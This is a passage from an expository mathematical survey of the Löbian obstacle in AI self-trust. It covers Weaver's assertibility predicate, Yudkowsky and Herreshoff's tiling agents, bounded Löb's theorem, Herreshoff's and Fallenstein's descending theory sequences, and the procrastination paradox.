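The chain can go on forever if each theory only has to prove that the next is consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) records a result of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that a program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories extending PA, each of which proves the next one consistent. Consistency is all a mathematician needs to accept a Π1 theorem from her advisor. However, PA cannot prove of any such sequence that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. The student in the parable claims to know something of this kind when she says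 it is obvious by induction that all the advisors checked their predecessors.

The guess is closer to the truth for stronger kinds of trust. A program can still list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each proving the 1-consistency of the next, and 1-consistency is enough to accept reports that a program halts. But no program can list such a sequence for 2-consistency, which a mathematician needs to accept reports like "only finitely many even numbers are not the sum of two primes". Łełyk and Walsh show that endless sequences for 2-consistency can exist if a program needn't be able to list them, depending on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. The known examples for plain consistency are artificial, built with self-reference or other tricks.

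Fallenstein suspected that the answer would involve ordinals. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, make this precise for theories that can also talk about sets of numbers. They consider statements of the form "for all sets of numbers, ...", where the rest of the statement mentions only numbers, and count T as below U if U proves that every such statement provable in T is true. Among theories that contain a standard base theory, ACA₀, and prove only true statements of this form, there is no endless descending sequence, whether or not a program can list it. Each theory therefore has an ordinal rank, which decreases at every step down a sequence. For theories that contain a somewhat stronger base, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a long-established measure of a theory's strength based on which orderings it can prove to have no infinite descent. Descending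 sequences that start from a theory of infinite rank can be arbitrarily long, but each one is finite.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver doesn't think the relaxed rule is sufficient, for a different reason from Fallenstein's. Suppose X is safe if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA proves that each case G(n) is provable, but not that G(n) holds for all n. It also doesn't prove □(∀n G(n)), or this statement with more boxes in front, because PA would then prove Goodstein's theorem. The relaxed rule therefore doesn't permit X, although the principal knows it could prove every case.

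The rule also fails for some statements of the form "A, or A is provable". Let A be Con(PA). PA proves "Con(PA), or PA proves Con(PA)", because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including Con(PA). Either alternative seems to justify acting as if PA were consistent. But PA proves neither Con(PA) nor Con(PA) preceded by any number of boxes.

A rule that ignores boxes altogether would be unsound. PA proves that if Con(PA) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

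Weaver's solution is to add a new predicate to the language. Write W(A) for "A is assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification for A exists. Weaver gives axioms for W, which include the following:

- **Capture.** A → W(A).
- **Inference.** W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B)).
- **Generality.** W(∀n A(n)) holds exactly when W(A(n)) holds for every n.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, W(A) → A, which he calls release, because accepting it would mean affirming that every justification is sound, including those that use release itself. Adding release would also make the system inconsistent, by a version of the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, capture would give W(L), which contradicts L, so L is false. With release, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded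 middle for sentences containing W, since otherwise he could derive W(0 = 1).

The full system consists of a theory S extending PA, the axioms for W, and an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. It proves that each of its own theorems is assertible, that is, □A → W(A) for every A, where □ now means provability in the full system. The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, and the inference axiom carries assertibility from earlier lines to later ones. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the conclusion is W(A), not A.

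Weaver replaces the relaxed rule with one under which W(A) permits any action that A permits. If a prover that uses the same system displays a lemma A, the principal can infer □A, and hence W(A). For Goodstein sequences, the principal can infer W(G(n)) for every n, and then W(∀n G(n)) by the generality axiom. In the last case, the principal can infer "A or W(A)" from "A, or A is provable", and W(A) then follows by capture.

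To act on W(A), the designers need some assurance that W(A) doesn't hold when A is false. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the system never proves W(A) for a false sentence A of arithmetic, and likewise for W(W(A)) and any longer stack. Consistency is not enough, since with S = PA + ¬Con(PA) the system proves W(0 = 1). The designers must therefore still believe that S is sound, but the principal can now use that belief in more situations, including some where PA alone could never justify the action.

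The system does not seem to close Fallenstein's gap. A prover that follows Weaver's rule may display A after proving A with any number of Ws in front, and if it leaves out the number, the principal learns only that some number exists. The principal has no axiom for removing the Ws, since Capture only adds them. Weaver's theorem also doesn't protect a principal that acts anyway, because it rules out a proof of 0 = 1 with any particular number of Ws in front, but not a proof that 0 = 1 is assertible at some unspecified level.

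### Objections to the problem

Commenters on Fallenstein's post doubted that any of this matters in practice. Real provers make mistakes, and one commenter thought that even a tiny chance of error would undermine both Löb's argument and the proposed solution. The reply was that a real agent would indeed need probabilities, which a later section covers. But researchers understood self-reference much better in ordinary logic, and some of what they learned there might carry over. An agent would also probably use deductive logic to study another agent's source code, even if it used probabilities to reason about the hardware.

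Allowing for error also leaves the original question open. A principal that is 99.9% sure the machine works correctly still needs a reason to think that A is true if the machine works correctly, and PA doesn't provide one. Errors do make long chains less useful. If each link has one chance in a thousand of being faulty, a chain of 1,585 links is free of faults only about one time in five.

Another commenter proposed that agents demand the actual proof every so many steps, and that those who receive it act as authorities for the others. People do something similar when they check a few important results and take the rest on trust. This is a good policy where it is feasible, and it fits Fallenstein's lesson because the distance to the last checked proof never exceeds the agreed number of steps. In the endless chain of advisors, the first demand would reveal that nobody has a proof to send.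 But the policy requires a proof short enough to send and check, and the principal wanted to use the display to avoid that work.

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that endless chains can occur only in infinite worlds, which cause many other difficulties. Fallenstein replied that ordinary mathematics can be used to describe and reason about such worlds. If a proposed system went wrong in an infinite world, one could probably turn the account of its failure into a formal proof that the system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system is useless in a finite world too. Fallenstein gives PA* as an example of such a system. One commenter suggested accepting the chain, because over an infinite history someone would surely have noticed a false theorem. Human advisors might notice one, but the advisors in the parable stand for fixed algorithms that never question what they receive.

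A version of the problem also arises in a finite world, where someone could build a machine with the principal's source code and put "2 + 2 = 5 is provable" in its memory. The machine would pass this on just as the advisors do, and a forged number of boxes would make the claim look better supported. The principal therefore has to verify where the machine's memory came from as well as how its program works. If the machine keeps a full record of its reasoning, the principal can check that record, but this takes as much work as repeating the computation.

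The remaining proposal is to trust predecessors by axiom. The first advisor states only theorems of some fixed theory, and each later advisor adds an axiom that the previous one is right. For example, if the first advisor uses PA, the second uses PA with reflection for PA. This works, but the theories grow stronger with each generation, and every chain leads back to the first advisor.

A similar proposal came up later in the discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, where one participant objected that adding a belief in the soundness of a logic L only produces a larger system that trusts L but not itself. The reply was that the other agent doesn't need to share this belief, because the first agent only has to trust proofs in L. This works for a prover that displays only what it has proved in L, but not for one that, like the principal, also accepts reports because of the added belief.

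Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to be able to trust the successors it builds, over an unlimited number of generations. The commenter who proposed trusting predecessors by axiom noted that the proposal does not achieve this. If agents instead trust their successors by axiom, each parent needs a stronger theory than its offspring, so the theories get weaker with every generation.

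## Letting the subordinate act on its own proofs

In the previous section, the principal came across a proof that the prover had already found. A parent that builds an offspring has to decide whether to accept its proofs before it has proved anything, and the offspring will then act without asking. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe tiling as the study of when agents keep their properties over time, and note that it began with agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. The basic argument comes from a draft report by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a November 2012 workshop, according to Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

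### The parent's argument for building an offspring

Suppose the parent, A1, controls the cooling of a warehouse. Its goal G is that the warehouse stays below 5 °C all year. If no agent intervenes, an old thermostat runs the cooling, and the temperature sometimes rises above 5 °C, but the stock survives. Call this harmless default outcome ∅. A1 is considering whether to build A0, a much faster controller.

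A0 may never find a proof, and so may never act. A1 can therefore hope to prove at most that building A0 leads to ∅ or G. To allow for this, each agent follows a slightly looser rule than "act only on a proof of G" and performs an action only after proving that the action leads to ∅ or G.

Let A1 reason in the theory T₁ and A0 in T₀, and suppose for simplicity that A0 performs at most one action. Write φ(b) for "if A0 performs b, the outcome is ∅ or G". A1 assumes that it builds A0, and argues:

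1. If A0 performs b, then T₀ proves φ(b), because A0's verifier lets nothing else through.
2. If A0 performs no action, the outcome is ∅.
3. For every action b, if T₀ proves φ(b), then φ(b) is true.
4. If A0 performs b, the outcome is ∅ or G, by lines 1 and 3.
5. A0 either performs an action or doesn't, so the outcome is ∅ or G, by lines 2 and 4.

A1 has now proved that building A0 leads to ∅ or G, so its own rule permits it to build A0. Lines 1 and 2 describe how A0 works, and A1 can prove them by studying A0's design without knowing what A0 will do. But line 3 is the reflection principle for T₀, restricted to sentences of the form φ(b), and A1 cannot derive it from A0's code.

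### Why the reflection step fails

Suppose both agents reason in the same theory T. For a single action b, line 3 becomes □φ(b) → φ(b), and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if it proves φ(b). For all actions at once, a proof of ∀b φ(b) yields a proof of φ(b) for each b, so line 3 implies "if T proves ∀b φ(b), then ∀b φ(b)". By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if it proves ∀b φ(b). A1 can therefore prove line 3 only if it can prove directly that whatever A0 does will turn out well, and in that case it doesn't need line 3.

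A concrete example also shows why this fails. Suppose A1 had a proof in T that every action of A0 leads to ∅ or G. A0 also reasons in T, so it could find the same proof. The proof would cover every action available to A0, including switching off the compressors in July. If A0's suggester proposed that, A0's verifier would approve it and the stock would spoil. A theory with true axioms cannot prove that this action leads to ∅ or G, so A1 has no such proof unless something else prevents the suggester from proposing such actions.

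Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when A0 is safe. If the axioms of T are true, every action that A0 takes leads to ∅ or G. Designers who believe those axioms can see this, but A1 cannot prove it in T. A1 also cannot prove that its own actions tomorrow will lead to ∅ or G, because it will then act on T-proofs that it has not seen today.

### Each generation gets a weaker theory

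A1 can prove line 3 if its theory includes reflection for A0's theory. Let T+1 be T plus the uniform reflection principle for T, let T+2 be T+1 plus uniform reflection for T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+2 can build one that reasons in T+1, which can build one that reasons in T. The agent that reasons in T can approve only offspring with theories weaker than T. If T is PA, for example, it could build an agent whose theory has only part of PA's induction.

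The theory T+ω contains the axioms of T+n for every natural number n. It proves reflection for each T+n, but by Löb's theorem it cannot prove reflection for itself. A parent that reasons in T+ω therefore has to choose some n and build offspring that reason in T+n. Even if it chooses a million or 10¹⁰⁰, only n further generations can follow before the theory is down to T.

The construction continues through larger ordinals, starting with T+(ω+1), which adds reflection for T+ω. The union of all the T+(ω+n) is T+(ω·2). A parent that reasons in T+(ω·2) might have ten generations of descendants, with indices ω+3, ω+2, ω+1, ω, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Choosing a larger index at the start or after ω would have given a longer line, but every line ends, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. The endless sequences of theories in the previous section do not come from this construction.

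The offspring also lose mathematical ability. PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem and PA doesn't, so an offspring that reasons in PA cannot justify an action that depends on the theorem, however fast it is. The parent can hand over the theorem as an extra axiom. A parent that has proved a sentence A and accepts reflection for PA can also prove reflection for PA + A. But the parent can pass on only results it already has, and people build more capable agents to get new ones.

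Even a small modification uses up a generation. An agent that replaces its sorting routine with a faster one has built a slightly different agent, and if it has to prove that the new version's actions will turn out well, the new version must reason in a weaker theory. After a million such improvements, an agent that began in T+1,000,000 would be reasoning in T.

### The three requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for three principles to hold at once. The parent should approve the offspring without predicting its exact actions (the Vingean principle). The design should be able to repeat indefinitely (the tiling principle). An agent should treat itself as part of the world, so that it judges building an agent by the same rule as any other action (the naturalistic principle). Designers can avoid the obstacle by giving up any one of the three.

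Without the Vingean principle, the parent, A1, works out in advance what its offspring, A0, will do. If A1 can prove that A0 will run the compressors at 70% all afternoon, and that this keeps the warehouse below 5 °C, A1 doesn't need reflection. A1 can also approve an A0 that chooses among 24 settings if it has proved each of them harmless. A0 might still choose better or faster than A1, but it could never take an action that A1 couldn't prove safe. The post *A simple model of the Löbstacle* argues that agents need to trust their successors because an agent that naively models its successor's decisions cannot rule out a bad one.

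Designers who give up the tiling principle can use the weaker theories just described. If they need only one generation, they can let A1 reason in PA+1 and A0 in PA, and the derivation works. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, favours a related compromise, in which the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" but the AI it produces can still become very powerful. The commenter thinks the obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves to superintelligence, but that a fixed level might make it easier to show that the AI has desirable properties. This compromise is reasonable as long as nobody needs the system to redesign the fixed part.

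The naturalistic principle is the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's split rule gives up. The rule treats actions on the outside world differently from changes to the agent itself:

- The agent may perform an external action if T proves that the action leads to ∅ or G.
- The agent may make an internal change if T proves that the changed agent will still follow this rule, including this clause.

To approve an internal change, A1 only needs to prove a fact like line 1, which it can do by reading the new code. It doesn't have to prove that the new version's theorems are true. Because the designers believe T, they can conclude that every external action in every generation leads to ∅ or G, with no limit on the number of generations. Weaver's relaxed rule similarly lets an agent act when it has proved only that a safety proof exists. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, also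 suggests that basic tiling works if agents prove that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety directly. He notes that someone else proposed this idea 13 years earlier.

The split rule depends on a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. The rule can permit A1 to write A0's program into its own memory, because that change is internal, but installing the same program on another computer is an external action, and the obstacle returns. The designers could count everything that A1 builds as internal, but they would then have to say which of those things are agents. A thermostat that A1 installs responds to its surroundings, and a firm that A1 hires makes decisions, but neither will act only on proofs in T.

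Internal changes also have external effects, which the rule for internal changes does not account for. For example, a new program that doubles the computer's power consumption heats the warehouse. The rule also makes every later version require proofs in T, so the agent can never adopt a new axiom as a basis for action, even if it finds excellent reasons to believe it.

### Could every modification come with a safety proof?

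One objection comes from program verification. No program can decide for every other program whether it is safe, yet engineers routinely prove useful things about particular programs. An agent that modifies itself can choose modifications that are easy to analyse. For instance, it could sort the possible states of the warehouse into finitely many groups and list the transitions between groups under a new controller, including a transition whenever some state in the first group could lead to some state in the second. The list may include transitions that never happen, but it will include every one that can. A program can check every path through the list, and if none leads to a harmful state, the controller is safe. For all other modifications, the agent could require that each proposal come with a safety proof.

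A1 already makes this demand. It builds A0 only if it has a proof that the result will be ∅ or G, even though this means rejecting many safe designs that it cannot prove safe. For a simple controller, A1 can construct the proof by following the program's behaviour. For example, if a counter falls by one on every pass through a loop, the loop must end. This is harder for A0, which acts on theorems that nobody has found yet. In the finite analysis, A1 would have to include a transition for switching off the compressors unless it could rule out that A0 will "prove" this harmless, which requires line 3.

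People who make the objection use the same kind of reasoning as line 3. They argue that the agent is safe because it accepts only modifications with a safety proof, which assumes that a modification with a safety proof is safe. The agent needs to be able to make the same argument about its offspring, which will approve offspring of their own. A1 cannot analyse its millionth successor line by line, because that successor will use design principles A1 doesn't understand, so A1 has to argue from how that successor came about.

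The objection is stronger for modifications that leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose A1 wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one. It can prove that both return the same lists and therefore, if speed makes no difference to its choices, that the new version will act as the old one would have. A1's original rule still forbids the change, because A1 cannot prove that even the old version's future actions would turn out well. But the designers can add a rule that permits provably equivalent replacements, and A1 can apply it without reflection. Milawa's upgrades need a similar proof that the new checker accepts only formulas the original could have accepted. Many software improvements are of this kind, but the added rule does not cover a better search method that leads the agent to actions the old version would never have taken.

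Critics also complained that the argument is abstract and that nobody had shown a realistic system hitting the obstacle. People predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound. Defenders conceded that they had only toy models, but doubted that ordinary reasoning is reliable enough for an agent that rewrites itself many times. They imagined a person running as a computer program who makes billions of small changes to their own mind. If one change in a million goes wrong, a billion changes include about a thousand mistakes. This is a good argument for very high reliability at each step, but it doesn't show that only formal proof can achieve it. The defenders acknowledged that some other safe form of reasoning might exist.

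### Provers with a limit on proof length

Real provers stop searching at some point. Suppose A0 considers only proofs of up to a million characters. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and its proof assumes that a theory can always combine two proofs into a longer one. A0 may not be able to do this, since two proofs of 600,000 characters together exceed its limit. This suggests that the theorem does not apply to A0, and that the obstacle arises only for idealised agents.

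Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for limited provers. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols". Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "if the controller with limit k switches off the compressors, the outcome is ∅ or G", and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. **If T proves that □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] holds for all sufficiently large k, then T proves p[k] for all sufficiently large k.**

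The limit f(k) only has to be large enough to fit Löb's argument, which is short. Its lines are the same for every k except where k itself appears, and writing k takes about log k digits. T must also be able to prove by calculation that it has a proof of a given length, and this second proof is only polynomially longer than the first. A limit of k symbols is therefore more than enough for large k. The theorem doesn't establish that a million characters is enough in a particular system, because that depends on how proofs are written in that system.

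Suppose the designers plan a series of controllers, where the controller with limit k accepts proofs of up to k symbols. They want A1 to approve the whole series with one general argument that whatever such a controller proves within its limit is true. If T could prove this, then by Critch's theorem it would also prove, for every large k, that switching off the compressors leads to ∅ or G. So limiting proof length doesn't make the general argument available.

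A1 can still approve one controller with a fixed limit m. T proves □ₘφ → φ for each m and φ, but, as with the finite consistency statements discussed earlier, the proof gets longer as m grows. Suppose it takes m² symbols. A parent that reads proofs of up to 10¹² symbols could then approve an offspring with a limit of a million, which could approve one with a limit of a thousand, which could approve one with a limit of about 30. All these agents have the same axioms, but each can use only proofs much shorter than its parent's. With the best known constructions, the limits would fall more slowly, but a parent still could not approve an offspring with a limit much higher than its own.

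For a broad class of theories T with finitely many axioms, *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* describes a program that writes a proof in T of T's own consistency up to length m. The program runs in time polynomial in m, and a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that it always succeeds. But if the offspring's axioms are strong enough to prove the parent's theory consistent, the conjecture in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* implies that the parent has no polynomial-length proofs of the offspring's consistency up to length m.

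Critch used the theorem to get agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two copies of a program play each other. Each reads its opponent's source code, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. If "both cooperate" has a short enough proof, both copies find it and cooperate. T can prove this conditional from the code, so by Critch's theorem, when k is large enough, T proves that both cooperate, and they do. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls this a solution to the Löbian obstacle that "leans into Löb" and contrasts it with its own logics, which avoid the obstacle.

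Critch's theorem can help an agent like A1 coordinate with its offspring when the outcome depends on what they prove about each other, but it does not give A1 a reason to believe the offspring's theorems about refrigeration. The two programs cooperate because they find a proof that they will, so the proof brings about what it proves. A proof that switching off the compressors is harmless has no effect on whether it is harmless.

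### Checking each proof at run time

A1 could also remain in charge and have A0 send it every proof before acting. A0 would then be a suggester for A1's verifier. Because A1 would have each proof itself, it would not need reflection for any action it approves, however many there are. It could accept proofs even from an offspring far more capable than itself.

The designers would still have to handle A1's decision to build A0 carefully. If A1 had to prove that everything it later approves on A0's suggestion will turn out well, it would again need reflection for its own theory. The designers can avoid this by letting A1 build A0 on the ground that A0 alone does not affect the warehouse, and then treating each later approval as a separate action. This works only if A0 cannot act except through its proposals.

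Run-time checking suits a system that makes a few important decisions with proofs of manageable length, such as changes to the week's cooling plan. It can be too slow for a fast controller. A parent that checks a billion symbols a second can keep up with 100 decisions a second if each proof has ten million symbols. If the proofs grow to a billion symbols, it can approve only one decision a second, however quickly A0 finds them. Short certificates alone do not solve this problem, because A1 would again need reflection to act on them.

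The parent also has to keep running and stay within reach. A probe that must react within a second cannot wait for a verifier on Earth. An agent that overwrites itself with a new version leaves no parent to check the new version's proofs. It could put a copy of its verifier into the new version, but it would then have to prove that whatever the copy accepts will turn out well, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

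## Constructions that allow an unlimited chain of delegation

A probe beyond its builders' reach needs a line of successors that can continue without anyone checking their proofs. If its designers use the theories T+n, the line eventually ends because each generation uses up a level. Marcello Herreshoff found a sequence of theories with no last level, in which each theory proves reflection for the next. Defining such a sequence in the obvious way leads to a contradiction, which his construction avoids by adding a condition.

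### Why the obvious definition fails

The first agent reasons in U₀, its offspring in U₁, and so on, so the numbers now rise with the generations. Each Uₙ is PA plus uniform reflection for Uₙ₊₁. Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to the next and none comes last. Stiennon writes up this result, by Will Sawin with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

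Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let B be the sentence "for every n, Uₙ is inconsistent". PA can prove that if PA proves B, then B is true:

1. Suppose PA proves B. Each Uₙ contains PA, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, by reflection for the sentence 0 = 1.
3. So Uₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, which is what B states.

By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves B. U₀ then proves both that U₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

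### Herreshoff's descending sequence

Herreshoff makes reflection conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The theory Hₙ is PA plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), where □ means provability in Hₙ₊₁.

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by a mechanical check. So Hₙ proves uniform reflection for Hₙ₊₁, and a parent that reasons in Hₙ can approve an offspring that reasons in Hₙ₊₁. That offspring can then approve one that reasons in Hₙ₊₂, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

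The argument against the U theories fails at step 2. To repeat that step for all n at once, PA would have to prove that every ψ(n) is true. This would mean proving that ZF is consistent, which PA cannot do.

To show that H₀ is consistent, one first reasons inside ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let k be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. PA can refute ψ(k) by calculation. The axioms that Hₖ adds to PA are therefore trivial, and Hₖ proves the same theorems as PA.
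3. ψ(k − 1) is true, so Hₖ₋₁ amounts to PA with reflection for PA, or PA+1. The theory before it amounts to PA+2, and so on back to H₀, which amounts to PA+k.
4. ZF proves that PA+k is consistent for every k. So H₀ is consistent.

ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, H₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if H₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If H₀ contained a contradiction, ZF could verify it by calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too, and so are the later theories, because H₀ proves everything they prove.

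Albert Visser published a sequence of this kind in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh give a version of his proof that uses the same condition about ZF.

The theories get weaker along the sequence, since Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ is consistent and Hₙ₊₁ does not. But every theory in the sequence still contains PA+k for every k. Each Hₙ₊₁ contains PA, so each Hₙ contains PA+1. Each Hₙ₊₁ then contains PA+1 too, so each Hₙ contains PA+2, and so on. Even the millionth offspring can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem.

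### The false theorem

Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, let I be the sentence "ZF is inconsistent", and let C be "for every n, Hₙ proves I". Again PA can prove that if PA proves C, then C is true:

1. Suppose PA proves C. Then Hₙ proves C as well, and so it proves that Hₙ₊₁ proves I.
2. Inside Hₙ, there are two cases. If ψ(n) is false, then n codes a contradiction in ZF, so I holds. If ψ(n) is true, Hₙ has reflection for Hₙ₊₁, so I holds because Hₙ₊₁ proves it.
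3. Either way, Hₙ proves I. This holds for every n, which is what C states.

By Löb's theorem PA proves C, and PA's theorems are true. So every Hₙ proves I, although I is false if ZF is consistent.

I is a Σ1 sentence, equivalent to "the program that searches ZF for a contradiction halts". Like PA + ¬Con(PA), the theories Hₙ are consistent but prove that a program halts although it never does. Suppose an agent that reasons in H₀ has the goal of being paid, and someone offers to pay it once the search program halts. The agent can prove that starting the program and waiting achieves its goal, so its rule permits it to do so, even though the payment never comes.

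### The procrastination paradox

Replacing ZF in the condition with another theory still leaves a false theorem, though a different one. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from the December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about any infinite series of theories that extend PA. If each theory proves the soundness of the next, all of them have only non-standard models, which means the ordinary natural numbers don't satisfy the axioms of any of them.

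The name comes from a story about putting off a task. Suppose a line of agents must ensure that someone presses a button. Agent n acts at step n and reasons in Hₙ. It searches, up to a generous time limit, for a proof that some later agent will press the button. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise, it presses it.

Agent n can prove in Hₙ that a later agent will press the button. Agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it alone. If it leaves the button alone, it must have found a proof in Hₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press the button, and by reflection that is true. So in both cases some agent after n presses the button. This proof is short, so agent n finds it well within the time limit. Every other agent finds the corresponding proof, so no agent ever presses the button.

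Each agent followed its rule correctly and had a valid proof of a false statement. In a non-standard model of Hₙ, some agent does press the button, but at a step larger than every ordinary natural number.

A deadline prevents this. If the goal is that someone presses the button before step 1,000, a finite calculation settles whether the agents achieve it. Because the theories Hₙ are consistent, if an agent proves that a later one will press the button in time, it is right. The difficulty affects goals that agents have to achieve eventually, with no deadline.

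The paradox also helps explain why the boundary for endless sequences of sound theories lies at 2-consistency. In a version without the time limit, agent n presses the button exactly if its theory doesn't prove that a later agent will. "A later agent presses the button" then means that for some later agent m, no number codes a certain proof in m's theory. This is a Σ2 sentence, one level more complex than Σ1, and reflection for such sentences is equivalent to 2-consistency. If a program could list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each proving that the next is 2-consistent, every agent would have a proof that a later agent presses the button, so again nobody would press it. But a 2-consistent theory doesn't prove false Σ2 sentences, so no program can list such a sequence.

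Pakhomov and Walsh established this limit by a different argument. If such a sequence exists, removing its first theory leaves another sequence of the same kind. The removed theory is consistent with the true statement that the rest of the sequence has the required properties, and it proves the 2-consistency of the theory that now comes first. The assumption that such a sequence exists therefore implies its own consistency, so the assumption is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

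Designers who want an endless line of offspring, in theories that a program can list, therefore have to give something up. They can accept false theorems, as in Herreshoff's sequence, or weaken the form of reflection that each parent has for its offspring.

### A sequence of sound theories

Each parent could limit reflection to Π1 sentences, which only requires it to prove that the next theory is consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that there are infinite sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next consistent. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives an explicit example, which came from work with Paul Christiano.

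Let Fₙ be PA plus the single axiom ψ(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁), where ψ(n) now refers to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. The consistency proof follows the earlier one. If the smallest contradiction in ZFC had the number k, F₀ would amount to PA with k successive consistency statements added, a theory that ZFC proves consistent.

Once we know that every Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, we also know that the axiom of Fₙ is true. We can't take this step for Herreshoff's sequence, because reflection for Hₙ₊₁ implies that all its theorems are true, and one of them is false.

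An agent that reasons in Fₙ can approve an offspring that reasons in Fₙ₊₁ if the goal is a Π1 sentence. "The warehouse never gets warmer than 5 °C" is a Π1 sentence, provided that a finite calculation can show whether the warehouse exceeded 5 °C before any given time. Fallenstein gives the example of not destroying the world, under the same kind of assumption.

The agent at the button cannot use the same reasoning to put off the task. "Someone presses the button later" is a Σ1 sentence, so an agent in Fₙ can't conclude that it is true from a proof in Fₙ₊₁. *Vingean Reflection*, a post about the problems left open after a later summer workshop, calls this kind of construction the consistency waterfall and lists it among those that avoid the paradox.

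Fₙ also proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ proves, because the extra axiom of Fₙ₊₁ is itself a Π1 sentence. The theories therefore get weaker, but Fallenstein observed that their proof-theoretic ordinals can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on every theory has the same ordinal. He conjectured that the ordinal is always that of PA.

An agent that uses these theories is mathematically weaker than one that uses Herreshoff's. Adding true Π1 sentences to PA doesn't make Goodstein's theorem provable, so none of the Fₙ proves it. Designers who need more mathematics have to start from a theory stronger than PA.

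Fallenstein notes that the condition can use contradictions in F₀ itself instead of contradictions in ZFC. To believe that the theories are consistent, the designers then need only believe in PA and the theories obtained by repeatedly adding consistency statements to it, without needing an opinion about set theory.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other construction uses one theory for every generation. It adds to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number, without specifying which. Call the theory K. Its axioms are those of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain κ, plus the following for each sentence φ:

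κ > 0 → (□_K φ → φ[κ − 1]).

Here φ[κ − 1] is the sentence φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if K proves "P runs for at least κ steps", the axiom lets an agent conclude that P runs for at least κ − 1 steps, provided κ is greater than 0.

Suppose each agent runs the warehouse for one day and then hands over to an identical one. On day d, an agent may act only if K proves that the action keeps the warehouse cold through day d + κ. Leaving aside the harmless default outcome, the parent can justify handing over as follows:

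1. The parent proves directly that the warehouse stays cold today, day d.
2. Tomorrow its offspring will act only if K proves that the warehouse stays cold through day (d + 1) + κ.
3. If κ > 0, then by the axiom the warehouse stays cold through day (d + 1) + (κ − 1), which is day d + κ.
4. If κ = 0, day d + κ is today, and line 1 covers it.
5. So the warehouse stays cold through day d + κ.

The parent has proved exactly what its rule requires. Its offspring uses the same theory and rule, so the argument works again the next day.

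Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the axiom gives φ[κ − 1] and not φ. To show that K is sound, one can use ordinary induction on the value of κ:

- **κ = 0.** The added axioms all begin with "κ > 0", so they are trivially true. The axioms of PA are true as well, and therefore so is every theorem of K.
- **From k to k + 1.** Suppose every theorem of K is true when κ is k. Now let κ be k + 1. Each added axiom states that if K proves φ, then φ is true with k in place of κ. That is the assumption, so the axioms are true, and so are the theorems.

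Every theorem of K is thus true whatever number κ stands for. If K proves that the warehouse stays cold through day d + κ, the designers can replace κ with any number and conclude that the warehouse stays cold forever, although each agent proves only that it stays cold through day d + κ.

K also avoids the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in K can prove only that if κ > 0, somebody presses the button later. It would need an unconditional proof to leave the button unpressed. If every agent had such a proof, nobody would press the button, and K would have proved a falsehood, which the induction rules out.

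Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft report nevertheless raises doubts about what it means to believe a theory like K. An agent that took κ to be 5 would not object to an action that ruins the stock on the seventh day. The construction works because the agent never learns anything about κ, but it is hard to say what an agent believes if it expects the warehouse to stay cold for an unspecified number of days.

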